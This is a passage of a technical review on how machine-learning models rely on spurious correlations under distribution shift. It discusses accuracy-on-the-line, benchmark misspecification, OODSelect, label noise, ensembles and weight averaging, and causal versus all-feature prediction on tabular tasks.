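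Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted all the nouns and measured what share of its above-chance accuracy each of eight other language models kept. With three possible labels, guessing is right 33% of the time, so a model whose accuracy falls from 93% to 63% keeps half. All eight kept more on the pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not", reversed the result in all seven models tested this way. None of the models could have memorised these pairs, so the cues must have come from how the pairs were written.

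With the sentences intact, the models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs and 98% to 100% on the others. They can evidently do the task without the cues, but a high score on new pairs in MNLI's style does not show whether they used them. As with AdversarialQA, collecting data adversarially seems to help. On ANLI, whose annotators tried to fool strong models, systems that answered without reasoning first kept 14% to 29% of their above-chance accuracy when the nouns were removed, compared with 36% to 72% on MNLI.

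The comparison between the two writing styles is less certain than the agreement among models might suggest. One volunteer checked most of the pairs, and the cue-free sentences were longer, so the missing cues may not be the only reason models did worse on them without nouns.

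## Benchmarks and averages that do not penalise reliance

Many standard OOD image benchmarks, and some question-answering datasets, seem to leave the training data's spurious correlations mostly intact. When a correlation breaks for some test examples, average accuracy over the whole test set can hide the drop in accuracy on those examples. Most of the evidence comes from comparing ID and OOD accuracy across many models.

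### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one point per model, the points often fall along a rising line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (two standard image datasets), satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating object orientation.

The line is straight only on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% covers the same distance as going from 50% to about 61%.

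If a background helps on the training source and misleads on the new one, models that rely on it more should have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so plotting one against the other should give a downward-sloping line. Studies almost never found one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, quote a large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues: "We did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

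OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across models even if every model relies heavily on a misleading cue. Suppose that classifiers in the two-cue model have a background weight of 2, and are trained at γ = 2 and tested under a reversing shift (γ = −0.5). Raising core ability from 1 to 2 raises ID accuracy from 98.7% to 99.6% and OOD accuracy from 50.0% to 67.3%. On the probit scale, all such classifiers lie on a perfect rising line. The more heavily they all rely on the background, the further this line lies below the diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. If core ability instead stays at 1 and the background weight grows from 0 to 2, ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls. The slope therefore depends on how the models differ from each other, as well as on the test data.

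Methods designed to ignore spurious features rarely beat ERM. *Domain Generalization* (2025) quotes a 2021 study by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who tested such methods on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets. No method outperformed well-tuned ERM by more than 1%. Either the methods fail to reduce reliance on spurious features, or reducing it does not raise accuracy on these datasets.

### Well-specified benchmarks

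Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks can fail to penalise reliance on spurious correlations. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use all the correlations in the training data still generalise well to its OOD data. In a well-specified benchmark, the spurious correlations change enough to harm models that rely on them, so removing that reliance has a measurable benefit.

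Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to illustrate the problem. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs, but many patients in the positive images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for tubes would do well at any hospital whose positive images also come mostly from treated patients. A test would penalise it only if it included enough untreated patients with collapsed lungs, or patients who have a tube for another reason.

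In an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), the condition is that the non-causal correlation either reverses or has a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio in the OOD data. In the two-cue model with μ = 1 and γ = 2 in training, ignoring the background beats ERM once γ in the test data drops below about 0.62. But a little reliance still helps at any positive γ, so a model that ignores a spurious feature can score higher than ERM on a benchmark and still score lower than a model that relies on the feature somewhat.

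Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The basic reason is simple. Accuracy on the line means that, for some positive slope a and small error ε, every model satisfies:

|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε

Suppose model A uses the spurious feature and has higher ID accuracy, while model B ignores it and has higher OOD accuracy. Subtracting one model's expression from the other's gives:

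(A's lead on ID data) + a · (B's lead on OOD data) ≤ 2ε

Both leads are positive, so both must be small if ε is small. In the two-cue model at γ = 0.5, ERM leads by 1.24 on ID data and the classifier that ignores the background leads by 0.11 on OOD data, both on the probit scale. With a slope of 1, ε would have to be at least 0.67, which is the distance from 50% accuracy to 75%, so the points would be too scattered to form a tight line.

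Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations. Most showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers concluded that these datasets are misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they also list the few datasets without this problem and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels.

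Other researchers had noticed the same gap in the benchmarks. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, such as a change from photographs to sketches, from correlation shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the label. Most earlier research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of the satellite images in WILDS, where the test images are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

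An experiment with clinical data suggests that both the tests and the methods are at fault. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to the data and flipped them in the test set. Specialised methods had a significant advantage over ERM only when the added correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than ERM trained without the added correlation, so they had removed only part of the reliance.

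### Choosing a benchmark

According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line. They also warn against averaging results across datasets and against selecting models with evaluations that do not reflect the intended deployment.

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, handwritten digits are coloured so that colour predicts the label, but the strength and direction of this correlation differ between parts of the dataset. A classifier that uses only colour would score 90% and 80% on two parts, and 10% on a third where the correlation is reversed. Its average of 60% would look mediocre despite the failure on the third part. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods show the same pattern,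 with high accuracy on the first two parts and poor accuracy on the third. When the training data also included a part with a reversed correlation, the worst result was much closer to the typical one.

Checking for a line is a useful first test of a benchmark, but the theorem doesn't imply that every benchmark without one is well-specified. Teney, Oh and colleagues describe other patterns that Wenzel and colleagues observed. The points form a horizontal line at low OOD accuracy if the shift is so severe that no model can do the task, and a vertical line if models have similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. Neither pattern is evidence that the test penalises a particular spurious feature.

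Benchmarks designed for spurious correlations can also rank debiasing methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods by worst-group accuracy on several of these benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, correlated only mildly with results on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and negatively with results on NICO++, another image benchmark. A developer therefore needs to know which spurious feature a benchmark tests and whether that feature is likely to appear when the model is used.

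### Falling lines that narrow model samples miss

The theorem's definition of accuracy on the line covers every model, but researchers can only plot the models they have trained. If these all rely on a spurious feature to a similar degree, the plot may still show a rising line even when the benchmark is well-specified.

Teney, Oh and colleagues showed that the choice of models can hide an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They used Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, where the training and test data come from different hospitals. They took ten trained networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

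They also retrained the last layer with a method that produces 24 different classifiers at once. Its training loss penalises pairs of classifiers that are sensitive to the same features, which pushes them to use different features. This gave another 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies.

Within a single network, longer training of the last layer usually raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The decline was clearer among the more diverse models, whose OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one past the OOD peak.

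Then they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one graph. The falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. Differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. Adding architectures may not help, because different architectures can share a bias toward simple features.

This is a counterexample from one dataset, and Teney, Oh and colleagues do not estimate how often OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. They also chose the diversity method's settings to give a wide range of ID accuracies, so the 24,000 models do not represent what developers normally train. They call this inverse pattern "misspecification" because ordinary training then optimises for the wrong goal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, for benchmarks on which ordinary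 training does well.

### Subsets with a negative correlation

A test set can also contain both examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. Take again a model that follows the shortcut on a fraction r of examples and answers the rest correctly with probability c. If the shortcut gives the right answer on a share p of the OOD examples, the model's average OOD accuracy is:

(1 − r)c + rp

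More reliance raises this average whenever p is greater than c. With c = 0.85 and p = 0.9, increasing r from 0 to 0.4 raises average accuracy from 85% to 87%, but on the 10% of examples where the shortcut fails, accuracy drops from 85% to 51%.

If researchers knew which examples these were, they could score them separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect for cases where they don't. It searches for a part of the OOD data on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

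1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same ID data. The study used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with many architectures, settings and kinds of pretraining.
2. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. Enter 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if it does not.
3. Choose a number of examples, S, and look for the S columns that give the lowest correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on those columns, both on the probit scale.
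4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise:

correlation + λ · (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The search uses 60% of the models. Another 20% are used to choose the best settings, and the reported correlations come from the final 20%.

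Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as negative. The next table gives the largest subset they list for each dataset, with figures from their detailed results. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models have less influence on it.

| OOD data | Examples | Pearson, all examples | Largest subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
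|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
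| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often give more negative correlations. On Terra Incognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 on all the images to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. For the 55,000 X-rays, the paper gives −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in its detailed results. The correlation is −0.83 for 50,000 X-rays and −0.99 for 30,000.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that using Spearman's correlation does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the toxic comments, but the subsets from PACS and from hospital 5 have positive Spearman correlations. On the 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, Spearman's correlation is only −0.22. In these cases, the negative Pearson correlation may depend on a minority of models with unusual accuracies.

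Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the NeurIPS abstract they write that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits these results better.

### Is the search bound to succeed?

Results from the held-out models partly answer the objection that anyone who searches thousands of examples for a negative correlation will find one. If the search had only exploited accidental mistakes by particular models, the correlation should largely disappear when other models classify the same examples. For the X-rays, it remained negative even when the search and the final test used different families of architectures, although its strength changed.

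Random subsets, another control, usually had the same positive correlation as the full data, except for some of the smallest. The correlation was 0.84 for 55,000 random X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected the images farthest from the training data in the representation of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. These subsets often had positive correlations too, so unusual-looking images do not explain the result.

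They also selected the examples that most models misclassify, to find out whether OODSelect simply picks difficult ones. They describe the correlation on these examples as close to zero, but it varies considerably with the size of the subset:

| Subset | OODSelect | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 X-rays | −0.93 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 X-rays | −0.98 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 X-rays | −0.99 | 0.26 |
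| 55,000 X-rays | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 25,000 toxic or non-toxic comments | −0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1,500 images from Terra Incognita | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| 800 images from VLCS | −0.33 | −0.23 |

The zeros for small subsets are probably uninformative. If every model gets all 1,000 of the hardest X-rays wrong, the models' accuracies do not vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The larger subsets are a better test. On these, the results for OODSelect clearly differ from those for selection by difficulty on the X-rays and the comments, but the difference is within the margin of error on Terra Incognita and VLCS.

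The size of a subset can also be misleading, because a correlation does not depend on how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose that a strong and a weak model classify 100 images:

- Both are right on 80 images.
- Only the strong model is right on 15.
- Only the weak model is right on 5.

The strong model gets 95 of the 100 images right, and the weak model gets 85. If we remove 11 of the 15 images that only the strong model gets right, it scores 84 on the remaining 89 images and the weak model scores 85. The strong model therefore does worse on a subset containing 89% of the images, even though there are only five images that only the weak model gets right.

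OODSelect can fill a subset in the same way, with examples that do little to distinguish the models. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. This claim is about average accuracy on a chosen subset, so it does not mean that the best model is wrong, or even worse than other models, on 75% of individual patients. The slope of the falling line would indicate the harm better than the size of the subset.

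For two models, such a subset exists whenever the weaker one is right on at least one image that the stronger one gets wrong, so its existence alone is weak evidence of a systematic failure. The evidence would be much stronger if the subset were large, accuracy on it fell steeply, and the pattern held for new models.

### What a negative correlation can come from

OODSelect finds examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, but it does not measure reliance on spurious features. Even a systematic failure can have another cause, so researchers still have to find out why these models do worse.

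One possible cause is wrong labels in the test data. A model that reads a mislabelled X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so more accurate models would score lower on these images even if they used no shortcut. The control that uses the most misclassified examples cannot rule this out, because weak models will often match the wrong labels by mistake, which keeps these images out of that group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images without any training on these datasets. These models' accuracy on the selected subsets correlated positively with their ID accuracy, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This is weak evidence against mislabelling. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. However, the subsets may also contain many correctly labelled images that all the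 trained models get right but only the better vision-language models do, which would produce a positive correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that vision-language models are robust, since both the ID and the OOD images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

On Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to pick infrared images and images of partly hidden animals, and to leave out images like those in training, such as centred bobcats in daylight. A model that relies on daylight would fail on the selected images, but they are also harder to classify by shape.

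For the X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared patient records in the selected subset with those in the full OOD data. A category of pleural conditions (conditions of the lining around the lungs) covered 68% of patients in the subset and 61% in the full data, while the share of images with no finding was almost the same. The share with support devices also differed, which would be consistent with a shortcut like the chest tube, but hospitals may also label these conditions differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by editing the suspected cue in the selected images and checking whether the models' answers change, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved the collarbone region.

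Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST to decide whether a digit is less than 5. They flipped some of the training labels at random and trained until the networks fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were flipped, but the correlation became negative when more were flipped.

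They found the same with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in a dataset where the region of the world was spuriously correlated with the label:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Complete | Positively correlated |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Complete | Negatively correlated |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Incomplete | Positively correlated, but less strongly |

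The spurious correlation therefore reversed the line only when the networks also memorised wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues report that noise without the spurious correlation was not enough to reverse it in these datasets either.

Their explanation involves nuisance features, properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task. A network can't reproduce a wrong label from core features, so it must use something else, such as an accidental detail of that image. After memorising many wrong labels, the network gives a little weight to a large number of nuisance features. Their effects may largely cancel out on in-distribution data, but when the data comes from a different source, many of them can shift in the same harmful direction.

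Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that the classifier uses k nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. The new source shifts them randomly, with a spread of at most σ and an average push of at least γ against the classifier's answer (this γ is unrelated to the one in the two-cue model). Let C be the largest score by which the classifier favours the positive label on any ID example. If kτγ is at least C, the probability that the shift makes a positive prediction flip is at least:

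1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

With weights of 0.1, a push of 0.5, a spread of 1 and C = 3, this is at least 46% for 80 nuisance features, 86% for 100 and nearly 100% for 200. The core features do not change, but enough small pushes to the nuisance features outweigh them.

Collecting more data may not solve the problem. If the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them for the network to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, larger noisy datasets improved in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

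A nuisance feature in this sense need not be spurious. A speck in a single mislabelled image does not predict the label across the training data, so it is not a shortcut. A developer who assumes that a shortcut caused a benchmark's falling line might try to remove a background cue, when correcting the labels or stopping training earlier would help more.

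## Higher accuracy from using more spurious features

A model can become more accurate on OOD data by relying on additional spurious features. If these features fail on different examples, the ones that still predict correctly can outweigh the ones that don't, so accuracy rises even though the model has learned nothing new about the task.

Suppose that a classifier tells cows from camels by cues that are not part of the animals, such as the background, the weather, the type of fence, the time of day and the distance to the camera. In the OOD pictures, each cue points to the right animal 70% of the time, and the cues fail independently of each other. A classifier that uses one cue is right on 70% of the pictures. One that takes a majority vote of three cues is right whenever at least two of them are:

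3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

With five cues, accuracy reaches 83.7%. But under a reversing shift that leaves each cue right only 30% of the time, the vote multiplies errors instead of cancelling them:

| Cues in the vote | Accuracy if each cue is right 70% of the time | Accuracy if each cue is right 30% of the time | Answers that change if one cue flips | Answers that change if all cues flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
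| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 26% | 100% |

The five-cue classifier uses more spurious features and gives each of them less weight, but its total dependence on spurious information has not fallen. It still uses nothing else, and the gap between its accuracy on the two kinds of data has grown from 40 points to 67. A researcher who edited one cue at a time would see reliance on that cue fall from 100% to 26% and might wrongly conclude that the classifier had become more robust. Measuring total dependence requires changing all the spurious cues together.

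The gain also shrinks if the cues tend to be wrong on the same pictures. If all five agree on half of the pictures, perhaps because those pictures are dark, accuracy is 76.8% instead of 83.7%. Even if voting raises average accuracy, it can lower accuracy on a subset of the test data where most of the cues are wrong.

### Spurious feature diversification

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of cancellation to explain why ensembles do well on OOD data. An ensemble combines several trained models, for example by averaging their outputs. Researchers already knew that ensembles improve OOD accuracy, but it was unclear why, since each model may rely heavily on spurious features.

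Their illustration has three animals. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. Model A uses shape and background, and model B uses shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

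Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree about the shape and disagree about everything else.

In the general theory, every spurious feature matches the label in the training data. In the OOD data, each feature keeps the value that matches the label with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a value at random from the three classes. At p = 0.9, a feature therefore indicates the right class 40% of the time and each wrong class 30% of the time.

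Suppose two models each use two core features and three spurious ones, with none in common, and every feature casts one vote. All three of a model's spurious features must point to the same wrong class to outvote its core features. After averaging, at least five of the six spurious features must point to the same wrong class to outvote the four core ones. At p = 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formulas give an accuracy of 91.9% for each model and 97.3% for the ensemble. Counting ties as half right reproduces their figure for the ensemble but gives each single model only 86.5%, so the advantage of averaging may be larger than they state.

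For a model with n_v core features and n_s spurious ones, Lin and colleagues show that OOD accuracy rises with this score:

score = (n_v + (1 − p)n_s) / √n_s

The numerator is the average lead of the right class over a wrong one, and the denominator reflects how much the spurious votes vary. Averaging two equally good models that share no features doubles the numerator but multiplies the denominator by only 1.41, so the score rises.

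This result depends on p never exceeding 1. At p = 1, the spurious features are useless, but they still don't indicate a wrong class more often than the right one. Suppose instead that a model has 5 core and 20 spurious features, and that each spurious feature gives a wrong class an average lead of 0.5. The score is then −1.12, and averaging two such models lowers it to −1.58. The theory therefore explains gains under shifts that randomise spurious features, but it doesn't guarantee them under shifts that reverse those features.

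The same formula can separate the three claims. Here the core features always have a total weight of 5, and p is 0.9:

| Spurious features | Weight on each | Total spurious weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.57 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.21 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.68 |

Adding spurious features at full weight makes the model worse. Spreading the same total weight over twice as many features makes it better, and combining two models that share their core features but not their spurious ones has this effect. Halving the weight without adding features helps even more, and a model with no spurious weight would make almost no errors in this theory. Using more spurious features is therefore less effective than relying on them less. Lin and colleagues defend using more as the practical choice because methods for discarding them need many training sources and strong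 penalties, which may be why those methods rarely beat ERM.

### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Developers can also average the models' weights into a single network. In earlier experiments, this often worked better on OOD data than averaging outputs. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer network, where one layer selects features and the other links them to classes.

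If both models have learned a feature, averaging their outputs makes it count twice as much as a feature that only one model has learned. Averaging their weights makes it count four times as much, because this strengthens the feature in both layers. Weight averaging therefore favours shared features, whether they are core or spurious.

Take two models with 5 core and 20 spurious features each, again at p = 0.9. A single model has a score of 1.57.

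| Features in common | Averaging outputs | Averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| All core features, no spurious ones | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| No core features, half the spurious ones | 1.81 | 1.19 |

In the first case, weight averaging halves the total spurious weight relative to the core weight, so the model depends less on spurious information. In the second, averaging amplifies the shared spurious features, and the averaged model does worse than either model alone. Two networks trained on the same biased data may well share their strongest shortcut, in which case averaging cannot remove it.

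### Experiments with ensembles

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which 32 coloured patches accompany each handwritten digit. In training, every patch reveals the digit. They trained two networks that differed only in their random starting point, then averaged their outputs:

| p | Better single network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.8% | 78.6% | 6.9 points |
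| 0.8 | 49.3% | 55.3% | 6.0 points |
| 0.9 | 26.6% | 29.3% | 2.7 points |

Each network had learned only some of the patches, and the ensemble used more of them. In a version with a single spurious feature, both networks learned that feature and combining them improved accuracy little. Because the experimenters controlled every spurious feature, this is good evidence that the ensemble gained accuracy by using more of them. OOD accuracy rose with no sign that the model had started using the core feature. The patches would not affect a classifier that relied on the digits, yet the ensemble misclassified 71% of images at p = 0.9.

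The evidence from photographs is less direct. Lin and colleagues examined WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that averages the weights of CLIP before and after further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet. They tested it on five variants of ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |

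The averaged model correctly classified many OOD images that both original models had misclassified, like the brown dog on grass. On two of the datasets, these images outnumbered the averaged model's net gain over the better original model, so it must also have misclassified some images that the better model got right. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction suggested that the two original models looked at different features and that the averaged model used more of them.

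These results don't establish that the features were spurious. Two models would also correct each other's mistakes if one recognised an animal's head and the other its legs. Nobody altered a known spurious feature in these photographs, so the gain of almost five points over the original CLIP doesn't show whether reliance on any such feature rose or fell.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the finding to text, reporting that ensembles of small language models did better out of distribution than larger single models. But training the models to differ, which had worked on a simple image task, did not appear to help. Concentrating on difficult examples led either to the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or to spurious correlations. Deliberately increasing diversity may therefore add little to what random training already provides.

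### Overconfident models in an ensemble

Errors cancel well only if the models have a similar influence on the result. In the brown dog example, suppose model B's outputs are three times as large. The totals are then 1.6 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 1.8 for camel, so the ensemble wrongly predicts camel, as B does. This happens whenever B's outputs are more than twice the size of A's.

Lin and colleagues found such an imbalance in WiSE-FT. On one difficult OOD dataset, the fine-tuned model was right on 37% of images, but its average confidence was above 70%. The original CLIP was much better calibrated, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

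Developers often correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's outputs. This doesn't suit WiSE-FT, which averages weights, and a rescaling chosen on ID data also did not work on OOD data. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the right class with a lower value such as 80%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Averaging the resulting model with the original CLIP raised OOD accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same.

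The two techniques also improved the fine-tuned model itself, from 53.8% to 56.6% on OOD data, which could explain the gain instead of any change in confidence. To check this, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging. This nearly matched the new method, so most of the gain probably came from restoring the balance between the two models. This is another case where OOD accuracy rose because a model combined its features differently, without removing any of them.

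### Causal features against all features

Researchers seldom know which features a model uses in images and text, but in tables of survey answers or hospital records every feature has a name, so they can choose which ones to include. Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* used such tables for the comparison mentioned earlier. In every task, the models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error.

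They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each had a natural shift. For example, they predicted income in New England from data on other US regions, and unemployment among people without a high-school diploma from data on people with more education. They sorted the features by their relation to the target, as these examples from the task of predicting diabetes illustrate:

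| Group | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | May influence the target, but the reverse may also hold | Obesity, diet |
| Anti-causal | Almost certainly an effect of the target | High blood pressure |
| Other | No clear causal link | Year of the survey |

Their "arguably causal" set also includes all the causal features. For each set, they tuned up to 23 learning methods, with 50 trials per method, and selected models by accuracy on ID data. The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models.

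The models with all the features were more accurate, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than the causal models did. In 15 tasks, their loss was statistically indistinguishable from that of the arguably causal models.

The anti-causal features gave the most surprising result. On their own, they predicted no better on ID data than always guessing the same answer, and in two of the five tasks that had such features they did extremely badly on OOD data. Yet adding them to the causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks, so discarding them because they performed badly alone would have meant lower OOD accuracy.

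Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of these datasets and published average accuracies. Theirs are averages over five random settings per method, without tuning. The methods include XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, an ordinary neural network, and three methods designed for shifted data:

| OOD accuracy | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
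|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For four of the five methods, nearly all the gain comes from the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raises XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowers the accuracy of three other methods. The experiments are strong evidence against using only a very narrow set of causal features, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

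### Objections to the causal comparison

Nastl and Hardt often classified very few features as causal, such as 5 of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital and 11 of 118 for predicting college completion rates. They acknowledge that their strict criterion may exclude real causes. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. These models perform poorly because they lack information, so their low OOD accuracy is weak evidence about whether causal relationships are stable.

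*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, the reply mentioned earlier, objects that some of the causal features were not stable. It examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relations to the target were among those that changed most between regions. The same was true of age and of difficulties with vision or memory in the public health insurance task. The paper suggests that these features were misclassified or that unmeasured variables affected both them and the target.

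Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying a single feature could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set of features. All the exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a student at a new school answers a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill affects whether the student answers correctly, but the mix of skills tested differed greatly between schools.

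These checks make it unlikely that one wrong label decided the outcome. They cannot rule out a better set of features, since the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets. They also don't address unmeasured causes, which no choice among the available features can make up for.

The severity of the shifts also affects which model does better. The reply includes a simulation in which the outcome depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features did better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same in the test data, but the causal model did better when their sign flipped. Nastl and Hardt ran their own simulations, shifting one part of the system at a time by increasing amounts. Using all the features was best except when the shift affected only the anti-causal features, and even then the causal model did better only if the shift was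 strong.

Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case where the shift would be severe. Researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. At home they would not get this treatment, so a model that treats asthma as a sign of safety could make dangerous mistakes. None of the 16 tasks tests for a reversal like this.

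The results therefore contradict the claim that causal features generally give better OOD accuracy under ordinary shifts. They do not show that the more accurate models used more spurious features, since a non-causal feature may be reliable wherever the model is used.

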